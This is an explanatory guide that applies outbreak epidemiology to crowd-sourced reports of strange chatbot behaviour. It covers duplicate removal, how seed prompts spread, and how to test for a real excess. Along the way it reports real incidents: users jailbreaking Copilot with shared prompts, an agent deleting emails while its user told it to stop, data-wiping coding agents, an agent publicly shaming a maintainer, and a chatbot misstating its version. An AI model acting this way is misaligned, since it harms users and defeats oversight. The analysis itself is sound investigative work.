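# Did an odd AI behaviour arise independently or spread through shared prompts? How to judge crowd-sourced incident reports

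## Why many people may report the same strange behaviour

People often post chatbot replies that startle them, and occasionally many users post much the same thing within a few days. The cause may be the model behind the chatbot, a change its developer made, a prompt that users copied from one another, or publicity, after which more people look for the behaviour. An investigator trying to tell these causes apart works much like a health department studying a disease outbreak, using reports from people who each saw only their own case.

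A report is one public account of something an AI system did, such as a post, screenshot, shared conversation or database entry. An incident is one actual occurrence of the behaviour. One incident can lead to hundreds of reports, and many incidents are never reported.

### Two waves of reports in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Examples in Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) include a garbled answer to the question of what a computer is and a jazz recommendation that repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. Other users had asked about mattresses or a basketball team. Some replies read as threats. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is broken again and it's being even creepier than usual* reports that one person with a coding problem received an answer that ended with a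 claim to be "in the room".

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an optimisation released that day, which introduced a bug into the step where the model picks its next word. A model handles words as numbers, and on certain configurations of the graphics processors that run it, the calculation came out slightly wrong, so the model produced words that made no sense. Some users had instead suspected the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. OpenAI announced its investigation at 11:40 pm, reported seven minutes later that it had identified the fault, and declared ChatGPT normal at 7:14 the next morning.

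Eight days after the gibberish began, Microsoft was explaining disturbing replies from its chatbot Copilot, which had demanded worship from some users and insulted others. Davalos and Bass (2024) reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that the company had found the behaviour came from a small number of prompts, which users had deliberately written to bypass its safety systems. The prompt that led to the demands for worship had been circulating on Reddit for at least a month, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it*. Microsoft's explanation may not cover every report. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, had posted an exchange in which Copilot gave contradictory answers to a question about suicide, and he denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky" to get it.

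The waves of ChatGPT and Copilot reports looked alike on social media, where people who did not seem to know each other posted screenshots of a familiar product behaving eerily. In an article about Copilot, the Daily Dot cited ChatGPT's gibberish as another case of a company struggling to control its AI. But the two problems needed different fixes. OpenAI had to repair software, while Microsoft had to block prompts.

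### The possible explanations

Seven explanations cover most clusters of similar reports. One is spontaneous emergence, in which the behaviour appears even though users have not picked up a prompt or idea from other users that elicits it, usually because the model has a stable tendency to behave that way. In a harmless example, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 replies compared time to a river. Two users can therefore report the same river metaphor without either having influenced the other.

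Much rarer tendencies also show up when enough people use a product. Google (2024) reported that its AI-written search summaries broke its content policies on less than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. At just under that rate, 700 million such queries would yield nearly a hundred violations, enough to fill a thread with screenshots.

Unconnected users may also report the same behaviour because of a common source, meaning one upstream cause, such as a model update or a software fault, that produces it in many conversations. Unlike a standing tendency, a common source takes effect on a particular date. ChatGPT's gibberish is the plainest example. Another is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the team's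 explanation that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

In user-seeded contagion, someone posts a seed prompt, a text that tends to elicit the behaviour when given to a model, and others copy, adapt or paraphrase it. Copilot's demands for worship fit this description. So, probably, do several well-known episodes on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where the agents seemed to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined how regularly 55,932 agents posted, reasoning that software keeps to its schedule unless a human intervenes. None of the six viral phenomena that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent, and four traced back to accounts with irregular timing. Irregular timing is indirect evidence of human involvement, but it is enough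 to make autonomous behaviour a poor default explanation.

Reporting contagion occurs when publicity makes more people notice and post about a behaviour whose true frequency has not changed. It is hard to confirm. Late in 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Growing complaints about an unchanged model suggest reporting contagion, but OpenAI did not say whether anything around the model had changed. A cluster of complaints from August 2026 could reflect either reporting contagion or a common source. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes how its writer saw ChatGPT swear unprompted, asked colleagues, who had noticed it too, and then quickly found two Reddit threads. Asking around like this will turn up incidents that nobody would otherwise have mentioned.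 But Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) points out that the complaints coincided with a new default model for free users, although OpenAI had not confirmed a link.

Sometimes reports far outnumber incidents because many accounts describe the same one. When Grok produced gibberish in August 2026, a user who had asked for a PDF received several paragraphs of random words. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) and The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) both include this reply, with the same opening words, so a tally that didn't check for duplicates would count it twice.

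People can fake reports of behaviour that never occurred. In May 2024, after people had shared odd answers from Google's search summaries, Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant, and Google said those summaries had never appeared.

Finally, earlier public text may have entered a later model's training data. Anthropic found that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from experiments in one of Anthropic's papers. The training data included about 150,000 published transcripts of those experiments, without the instructions that explained the fiction. If Anthropic had released that version, people who had never communicated with each other could have come across the same invented company.

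These explanations often act together. A user notices a spontaneous behaviour and works out a prompt that reliably produces it. Others copy the prompt, journalists write about the copies, and people with older examples come forward. Google's account of May 2024 describes a chain of this sort, in which one week of posts mixed a genuine weakness with deliberate prompting and forgery. Its system did advise eating rocks, because one of the few web pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. "Practically no one" had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Google also saw nonsensical new searches, apparently aimed at producing errors, and some of the posts were fake.

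The July 2025 update to Grok produced the "MechaHitler" replies, which users turned into a meme. Soon a newer version, Grok 4, was finding the meme online. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web when someone asked for one. The old text came back through live search, without retraining.

### Why conversations with one model are never independent

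People who have had no contact with each other may report the same strange behaviour because they are using the same model. Every conversation with a given model runs on the same weights, the billions of numbers, fixed by training, that turn a prompt into a reply. The conversations therefore never have independent origins, and similar replies are to be expected.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are. They gave 23 models 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each, and scored how close the answers were in meaning on a scale where identical texts score 1. Two answers to the same prompt averaged 0.857 when they came from one model, 0.750 when they came from two different models, and 0.657 when they came from two people. The human figure is based on only about three answers per prompt, but answers from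 one model were more alike than answers from different people in every language and under every measure they tried.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which gave the effect its name, reported heavy overlap between different models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas still passed the 0.8 similarity threshold that the earlier paper treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed it two to three times as often, however, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity.

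Similar replies are poor evidence that users copied one another, even when the replies come from rival companies' models. Asking whether the behaviour arose independently therefore has to mean asking whether anything passed between the users, such as a prompt, a turn of phrase or an idea of what to ask. The users' prompts are more direct evidence of this than the replies, because replies can be similar when they come from the same model weights, and people have no shared weights that would make them type similar prompts.

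### Why the same chatbot behaves differently from one session to the next

Even with shared weights, the same prompt can give an alarming reply to one user and a bland one to the next, because a model draws each word at random, favouring the likelier ones. IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells* describes its reporter's own test, in which Copilot gave a friendly answer to the notorious prompt. Microsoft may have already blocked the prompt, or the answer may have been friendly by chance, since a prompt that works one time in five will still fail on most single tries.

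Many people may also see the same behaviour because of the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer, or a company building on the model, places at the start of every conversation and that the user never sees. Changing it changes the chatbot's behaviour for everyone at once, without changing the model's weights. In May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Because each product can have its own system prompt, the same model may behave oddly in one app and normally in another.

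Memory features carry details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, and custom instructions add the user's standing preferences. Earlier messages in the same conversation also affect replies. The TechRadar writer, for example, had already typed "God damn" before ChatGPT swore. Investigators therefore prefer to test in a clean session, a new conversation with no memory or custom instructions.

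The model itself can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents such an update to two models on 7 October 2026. OpenAI announced that update, but developers also make updates without announcing them. Asking the chatbot which version it is does not help much. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode gave its model as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee then explained that it was running an older model.

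A chatbot's explanation of its own faults deserves little trust. When Grok produced gibberish in August 2026, the Grok account on X blamed a "rare temporary generation glitch". Gizmodo treated this as the malfunctioning chatbot's own explanation, while The American Bazaar printed it as a company statement. *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in the OECD's intergovernmental register of AI incidents, includes an AI-written summary reporting that xAI acknowledged a bug.

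A model's main training data contains no text written after its training cutoff date. Posts about a strange behaviour can therefore shape a model only if they were written before its cutoff, or if the chatbot can search the web.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Affected models | In a clean session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous emergence from a stable tendency | Steady from the model's release | Prompts vary; replies are alike | One model or family, sometimes rivals too | Recurs at some rate with ordinary prompts |
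| Common source | Abrupt start, often an abrupt end | Prompts are ordinary and unrelated | Only products that received the change | Recurs until the developer fixes it |
| User-seeded contagion | Rises after someone posts the prompt | Prompts share distinctive phrases | Any model on which the prompt works | Recurs with the seed prompt, rarely without |
| Reporting contagion | Reports jump after publicity; incidents do not | Posts borrow a label; prompts vary | Same as before the publicity | Recurs at the old rate |
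| Repeated accounts of one incident | A burst after the first post | The same exchange, word for word | One | May never recur |
| Fabrication | Often follows a genuine viral case | Imitates earlier posts | Whichever the forger names | Does not recur |
| Earlier text in training data | Starts with a later model | Names and phrases from the old text | Models with a later cutoff | Recurs, most often when the prompt resembles the old text |

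No single column is enough to identify the cause. User-seeded contagion and reporting contagion both produce a surge of reports after a viral post, and telling them apart requires the users' prompts. A tendency that arrives with a new model starts as abruptly as a software fault. Failure to reproduce the behaviour is even weaker evidence. The technology site TechCrunch could not reproduce Grok's gibberish in August 2026, which is consistent with either a fault that affected only some users or one that had already ended.

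### What hangs on the answer

If the behaviour is a stable tendency of the model, the developer has to work on the model itself. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on prompts from the troublesome paper, paired with responses based on the behaviour of an older model that had never seen the transcripts, and this removed most of the invented details. If the reports have a common source, the developer has to find the change that caused them and undo or repair it, and retraining the model would be wasted effort.

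Blocking a prompt is quick and suits cases where users spread a behaviour by sharing that prompt, as long as the prompt is the cause. If Fraser described his exchange accurately, Microsoft's filter blocked the copied text but left at least some of the underlying weakness in place. To avoid that mistake, Google aimed its repairs at whole classes of query, such as nonsensical questions, instead of the individual searches that had gone viral.

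When the surge comes from repeated accounts or reporting contagion, the first step is to correct the count, using rules for deciding which reports describe the same incident. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) groups all the Copilot reports as one incident caused by one crafted prompt. That works for a register, but it doesn't help estimate how many people encountered the behaviour. Even after the count is corrected, the behaviour may need fixing, whether or not it existed before the surge. If the screenshots are forged, or if one harmless reply arose by chance and has not recurred, the developer can reasonably leave the model unchanged.

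## Collecting reports and deciding what counts as one case

An investigator should decide what counts as a case before counting any. Epidemiologists do this with a case definition, a written rule for deciding whether someone has the condition under investigation. *Lesson 6*, an outbreak training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), places this step just before the systematic search for cases and calls for applying the same criteria to everyone.

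### Writing the definition first

A case definition combines signs of illness with limits on person, place and time. One example in CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* covers students at a particular high school who developed a fever and cough between 4 and 24 January 2023. A school nurse could apply it without knowing or guessing the cause of the illness.

For a chatbot, the signs are what it visibly did in a conversation. The product and model version serve as the place, and the date is the day of the conversation, which may be weeks before the post reporting it. A definition for the Copilot reports of February 2024 might cover any conversation that month in which Copilot told the user to worship or obey it.

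That definition leaves out the prompt that users were passing around because the prompt is the suspected cause. CDC says that including the suspected cause in a case definition is a common mistake. For example, if investigators suspect that working in the west wing of a building made people ill, they should count sick people throughout the building and then compare the wings, because if they counted only people from the west wing, every case would come from there.

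An investigator can make the same mistake by basing the definition on the first post that went viral. Suppose the chatbot in that post gives itself an unusual name, and the investigator searches social media for the name. Every post the search finds will contain it, so the shared name is not evidence of copying. The posts will look as if they came from one text even if the chatbot gave itself other names in conversations with hundreds of users whose posts the search missed.

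A safer definition draws on several early reports, including some that attracted little attention, and describes the behaviour in ordinary words. The investigator can then record the name for each case and count how many cases share it. Restricting the definition to "unprompted" behaviour causes the opposite problem, because it removes every case with a visible seed prompt at the start and makes the remaining cases look more spontaneous than the full set.

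Because evidence varies in quality, outbreak investigators grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed. CDC reprints the Pan American Health Organization's criteria for meningococcal disease, in which a sudden fever with a sign such as a stiff neck makes a suspected case, cloudy spinal fluid makes it probable, and a laboratory test confirms it. A similar scale for chatbot reports could be:

- Suspected: someone describes the behaviour, or posts a screenshot that does not show the prompt.
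- Probable: a screenshot or pasted transcript shows both the user's message and the reply, and the product and date are known.
- Confirmed: the developer's own systems show the exchange, through a share link, an account export or a log.

Confirmation on this scale means that the conversation took place. It does not settle why the chatbot replied as it did.

One part of the medical scale, upgrading a case because it is linked to a confirmed one, does not suit chatbot reports. During an epidemic, a suspected case of meningococcal disease also becomes probable if the patient has a link to a confirmed case. Similarly, when a few passengers on a cruise ship test positive for norovirus, US investigators usually presume that others with the same symptoms have it too. In a chatbot investigation, investigators are still trying to find out whether the cases are linked, so upgrading a report because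 it resembles a confirmed one would assume the answer.

Investigators often begin with a loose definition that includes all three grades, to see how far a problem extends. They drop the weaker grades before testing an explanation, because false cases can produce misleading results. For a new disease, they may instead start with a narrow definition, as they did for AIDS and SARS, which they could broaden once they had laboratory tests.

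Whenever the case definition changes, the investigator has to apply the new version to every report again. A CDC practice exercise lists seven people suspected of having eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, a muscle and blood disorder that appeared in 1989. Four of them meet the original definition, which was based on a high count of one type of white blood cell. The revised definition lowered the required count and added disabling muscle pain. Four people meet that one too, but they are not all the same people.

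### What each kind of source preserves

A screenshot can capture almost anything, including the work of coding agents that have no sharing button, and the person who posts it often adds an explanation. But a screenshot leaves out whatever the user cropped or scrolled past, and anyone with image-editing software can alter the rest.

A share link is a web address, created by the chatbot's own service, that shows a stored conversation. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study of misbehaving AI systems that used share links among its evidence, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) consider these links impossible to fake. That makes a link good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence of why, because it may not show all the text that influenced the reply.

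ChatGPT users, for example, can write custom instructions of up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a shared link do not see these instructions. A user could therefore instruct ChatGPT to demand worship, then ask it about the weather and share a genuine link in which the demand seems unprompted.

Memory can also leave a gap in a report. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It may list some of these under a reply as "Sources", but shared links omit the memory sources, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Even the account's owner may see an incomplete list, so a cooperative reporter cannot always reconstruct what was in the model's context.

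A link may not show the whole conversation either. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes links limited to a single response. A link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, and stops working if the user deletes the conversation or the account. Investigators should therefore save a copy when they first open a link. They should also ask whether the reporter started the conversation, since anyone who opens a shared conversation can continue it in their own account, with the earlier messages acting as a very long seed prompt.

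Talking to the reporter can recover much of what is missing. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 82 messages each. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next three messages. A screenshot of the chatbot's declaration could easily leave out the user's earlier one. Full logs are hard to collect at scale because few people will hand over years of private conversation, and those who do may be unusual.

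### Reports, incidents and variants in public databases

Incident databases usually preserve less of the conversation because they rely heavily on journalism. Researchers often cite the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. These three index similar public reports by different methods, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Each also defines an incident in its own way, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out, so their totals cannot be compared directly.

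The AI Incident Database has the clearest units. In its first two years, it gathered more than 2,000 reports describing more than 300 incidents (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). The paper defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and an issue as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

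They also introduced the variant, an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on file. Their example is a facial recognition system at Israeli checkpoints. If each misidentification of a Palestinian counted as a separate incident, the editors would have far too many to process, so each one after the first would become a variant. Text and image generators create the same difficulty because they can repeat a fault thousands of times. Each variant has its own number after the incident number, so researchers can cite a specific event.

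This is a sensible way to save labour, but it is poorly suited to investigating causes, because an editor must already believe that a conversation shares a cause with the first to file it as a variant. Two disturbing Copilot conversations might involve the same product and similar harm even though only one began with the copied prompt. The editor cannot know whether the second is a variant until someone has traced the prompts.

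The OECD monitor, which treated all the Copilot reports as one incident, groups events much more coarsely. It builds its entries from news coverage and uses AI to classify them. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* records the nearly 700 incidents in the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues as one incident. The entry lists 15 articles about the study. The monitor's software labelled 14 of them as describing an incident and the other as describing a hazard, meaning a potential harm, because no direct harm had been reported. A researcher would therefore get a count of one from the entries or 15 from the articles.

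### From 3.4 million posts to 895 credible reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched the social network X instead of news reports. They looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what users or developers intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions or bypassing safeguards. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a share link. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

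| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search of X | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by a cheap, fast model | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring by a stronger model | 895 credible reports |
| Grouping by similar wording | 809 clusters |
| Merging by product, action and date | 690 clusters |
| Corrections after review | 698 incidents |

The screening model was instructed to keep any doubtful posts, but it still removed 94.6% of all posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and a post needed at least 5 to count. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an innocent one, although the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor.

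The incident count depends heavily on that threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. If the researchers had required a score of at least 6, they would have reported 182 incidents from the same posts.

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. The researchers then ran nine models three times each and compared their scores with a human consensus, usually the average of the two experts' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the consensus, at 0.77.

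This does not show that the model was a better judge than the humans. An average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts they used to report its result.

A more serious limitation is that the 52 test posts were chosen to include examples of each behaviour, whereas in real use only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. When true cases are this rare, even a tiny error rate matters. If the model wrongly passed one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about 460 of the 895 credible reports would be false, and a test on 52 posts cannot rule out an error rate that small.

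The scoring instructions also assigned 0 to posts in which the user had deliberately engineered the behaviour, unless the AI went beyond what the prompt called for. That suits a study of scheming, but it means that the suspected cause, the prompt, helps decide which posts count as cases. The 698 incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of strange behaviour on X came from seed prompts, because the scoring removed the obvious examples. Some less obvious ones may remain because the screenshot left out the prompt.

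### Checking that a report is genuine

Shaffer Shane and colleagues considered four ways a report could mislead them. Someone might fake a transcript, exaggerate what happened, mistake an ordinary error for scheming, or present a laboratory experiment as everyday use. They told the scoring model to reject advertisements, scams, memes and jokes, and to give 0 to any post without a transcript. They also told it to mark down posts with unclear context, assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and choose the lower of two possible scores. They did not count reports from experiments as incidents.

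These precautions probably removed many careless fakes. But the model judged plausibility from the post alone, and a competent forger would write a plausible post. The transcript rule also let through a report that an agent had published malicious software packages, even though the report consisted of an email exchange.

Outside records provide much stronger support. In the study's highest-scoring incident, the only one to receive an 8, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which was not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour. Few reports have this much evidence about both the event and its possible cause.

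For an ordinary chatbot report, the investigator can ask for a share link to the full conversation, check that the link leads to the developer's website, and compare the conversation with the screenshot. If custom instructions matter, the reporter can request an export of their ChatGPT data, which includes them. If an agent changed files or sent messages, the affected service may have its own record. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend contacting the reporter when a use of the data requires more certainty.

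### Removing duplicate reports

The researchers next grouped the 895 reports by incident. They first compared short, model-written summaries of the posts. They turned each summary into a list of words and word pairs, gave rarer terms more weight, and used software to score the similarity of every two lists from 0 to 1. Grouping summaries with an average similarity of at least 0.45 produced 809 clusters.

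People can describe the same event in different words, so the second stage used a looser test. It merged two clusters if they involved the same product and type of action, all their posts fell within a 60-day period, and their average similarity was at least 0.15. This stage made 119 merges and left 690 clusters.

The third stage was a review of every group with three or more posts. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as software used for it, so a model apparently did some of the work. The review confirmed that 112 posts concerned one event, in which an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Those posts made up an eighth of all the credible reports. Without duplicate removal, that event would have counted for more than any other incident in the study.

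The review also found six reports that the software had wrongly combined. All of them involved Claude deleting data, but the users and circumstances were different. One user lost a database during an upgrade, another lost a Downloads folder, and a third had a script that removed about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. The 60-day limit didn't keep these reports apart because it applied to each merge separately. If a December report matches one from January, and the January report matches one from March, all three end up together.

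Splitting this group added five incidents, and splitting a group of five reports about the coding tool Replit added four more. Merging two groups about the matplotlib agent removed one. These changes raised the total by eight, to 698. The study's much-quoted 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents is based on that total.

The Replit correction probably went too far. By the researchers' descriptions, one of the five posts was a later report of a database deletion already in the group, another was a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and a third was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. They still counted each as a separate incident. The database deletion may also fall outside the search window. The paper cites news coverage of a Replit deletion from July 2025, three months before the window opened, and a post from October could easily be about the same event. Recording the date of the conversation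 as well as the date of the post would prevent this kind of error.

### What medicine databases do about duplicates

Medicine safety monitors have dealt with duplicate reports for longer. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, holds 44 million reports, and a doctor, a manufacturer and a national regulator may each have described the same patient. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) defines duplicates as unlinked reports of the same case in a specific patient at a certain time. A program called vigiMatch searches VigiBase for them.

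Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, set out the original method, developed with two colleagues. It compares two reports field by field, and each field contributes a score:

score = log₂ (probability of this pair of values if the reports are duplicates ÷ probability if they are unrelated)

The total score is the sum of the scores for each field. Agreement on a rare value adds more points than agreement on a common one. Two reports from Iceland gained 18.45 points for sharing a country, while two from the United States gained 1.03. A disagreement lowers the score, and a missing value leaves it unchanged.

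In a test on 1,559 Norwegian reports, the method flagged 17 pairs, including 12 of the 19 known duplicates, for a recall of 63% and a precision of 71%. One of the five apparent false positives turned out to be a real duplicate, sent in by two doctors at the same hospital.

However, rarity depends on the population. Barrett and colleagues found that a version in routine use performed badly on reports from two African countries, where the usual drugs and side effects differed from the worldwide pattern. In one country, it flagged 42,933 pairs of suspected duplicates among 19,042 reports, and none of the 15 pairs they checked was a duplicate. Their new version uses each country's own frequencies for drugs and side effects. Its overall precision was 54% for drugs, compared with 41% for the older method, and 92% for vaccines.

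Chatbot investigators could make the same error. A model may often use a phrase that is rare in ordinary English, just as most models compare time to a river. Two posts that quote the phrase may then seem to describe one conversation when they describe two. Investigators should judge the match by how often that model uses the phrase.

### Grouping incidents by where the prompt came from

The reports in three of the wrongly flagged pairs in Norway all came from one dentist, who had seen the same reaction to the same drug in several patients. They were not duplicates, because the patients were different people. But Norén and his colleagues noted that such a cluster would generally be weaker evidence of a real problem than reports from independent sources.

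The same is true of a shared prompt. If 50 people paste it into Copilot and each receives a demand for worship, there are 50 separate incidents. Even perfect duplicate removal should leave all 50 in place, because it merges reports of the same incident and does not group separate incidents caused by the same prompt. Anyone who treats the 50 as independent discoveries will greatly overestimate how readily the behaviour appears without the prompt.

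Investigators therefore also need to group incidents by the origin of the prompt. Imagine 20 posts about a chatbot that claims to be trapped. Twelve describe the same conversation, and the other eight each describe a different one, which makes nine incidents. Through interviews, investigators establish that five of those eight users copied their prompt from the widely shared conversation, so six of the incidents have one origin. If the other three have no known connection, the 20 posts have at most four independent origins.

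"At most" is necessary because an undiscovered link could reduce the number further. For the same reason, incidents of unknown origin should have their own category rather than count as independent by default. The investigator can call a link documented when the user names the source of the prompt, and probable when the wording is distinctive and the user could have seen the earlier version. Comparing the wording of prompts can identify possible links, but it cannot show what a user had read.

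The investigator's list should have separate columns for the two groupings, so that a mistake in one does not affect the other. Barrett and colleagues made a similar distinction when they checked their program's results, labelling pairs of reports as duplicates, otherwise related or not duplicates. Reports from two people who used the same prompt would count as "otherwise related".

### The fields a report form needs

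Most public posts lack the information for this second grouping, so the investigator has to ask for it. A useful form would include these fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message from the beginning, as text, with a share link and a saved copy |
| Product and model version | The app and the model shown in its menu or settings, because the chatbot's own answer may be wrong |
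| Time of the conversation | Date, hour and time zone, separately from the date of the post |
| Memory setting | On or off, with any sources listed under the reply |
| Custom instructions | The exact text in force at the time |
| Origin of the prompt | Written by the user, copied, adapted or suggested by someone else, with a link to the source |
| Earlier reading | Posts, articles or videos about similar behaviour that the user had seen before the conversation |
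| Other attempts | How many times the user tried, including attempts that produced an ordinary reply |

The question about earlier reading matters even for users who wrote their own prompts, because an idea can spread between users even if they copy no text. Someone who has read that a chatbot claims to be trapped may ask it, in new words, whether it feels free.

The order of the questions can affect the answers. CDC suggests asking patients what they were exposed to before they fell ill, what they think caused the illness, and whether they know anyone else who has it. Similarly, an investigator should ask reporters how the conversation came about before showing them the suspected prompt. Someone who is shown the prompt first may recognise it from later publicity and wrongly remember having read it before the conversation. Reporters who cannot remember should be able to answer "don't know",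 which the investigator should record as missing information rather than as evidence for or against a link.

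## Testing whether there is an excess or only more reporting

Removing duplicates and grouping incidents by origin gives an investigator a better count, but even a perfect count cannot show that a behaviour has become more common. The number of incidents that reach the public depends on three quantities multiplied together:

reported incidents = conversations × rate of the behaviour per conversation × share of incidents that someone posts

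An outsider sees only the number of reports. If it doubles, the model may be misbehaving twice as often, but it may also have twice as many users, or its users may have become twice as likely to post what they see. Calculating the rate of misbehaviour requires the number of conversations, which usually only the developer knows. In their study of scheming reported on X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how prone models are to scheming, because posts don't show how often a model had the chance to scheme and did not.

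### Drawing the boundary before counting

Health departments have a similar problem when residents suspect that their town or school has had too many cancers. People in the United States report more than 1,000 suspected clusters to state health departments each year. The current CDC guidance, *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2022), defines a cluster as more cases than expected of the same cancer, or of cancers with related causes, among a group of people in a given area and period.

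Investigators calculate the expected number of cases from a reference population, usually the whole state. For each age group, they multiply the number of local residents by the state's cancer rate, then add up the results. Dividing the observed cases by the expected cases gives the standardised incidence ratio, which is 1 when the two are equal. In the guidelines' worked example, a county has 650 cases against 656 expected, a ratio of 0.99. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation, runs from 0.92 to 1.07.

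The choice of boundary can change this answer. In the same example, residents in their forties have 50 cases, while the state's rates predict 20. That ratio of 2.5 is too high to attribute to chance, even when four age groups are compared, but the excess doesn't show in the county total. Foster and colleagues warn that changing the area of interest can create a cluster as well as hide one. They advise investigators to define the area in advance and choose the reference population before calculating the ratio.

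An investigator creates a false cluster by looking at the cases first and then drawing a boundary around the densest group. This is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the closest bullet holes. With 50 chatbot models, 20 kinds of odd behaviour and 52 weeks in a year, there are 52,000 combinations in which to find a cluster, and a chance fluctuation with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear in about 52 of them. People post about the most striking ones, so an investigator who starts from a viral thread is starting from an excess that was selected because it was striking.

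The remedy is to write down the behaviour, products, dates, platforms and comparison models before counting, then test the suspicion on reports other than the ones that raised it. In a cancer investigation, next year's diagnoses could serve this purpose. Later chatbot reports are less suitable because the thread may have prompted them. Conversations from before the thread, or reports from a platform where few people saw it, are a better test.

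The CDC guidelines have three phases, which spare a department from mounting a full study after every alarm:

- In the first phase, staff record which cancers worry the caller, the patients' ages, the area and period, and how the caller learned of the cases.
- In the second, they calculate the ratio and complete a form with ten criteria covering the cancer data and possible environmental hazards. If every answer is no, they send the caller a written summary and continue routine monitoring.
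- In the third, they consider whether a study could produce a meaningful answer with the available cases and data. If so, they write a formal case definition and choose a design, such as comparing patients' past exposures with those of people who do not have the cancer.

Staff are not supposed to let statistical significance decide the matter at any stage. They also check for ordinary explanations, such as a screening campaign that has found more cancers although no more people have the disease. The chatbot equivalent is reporting contagion, in which seeing reports leads more people to file them even if the behaviour has not become more common.

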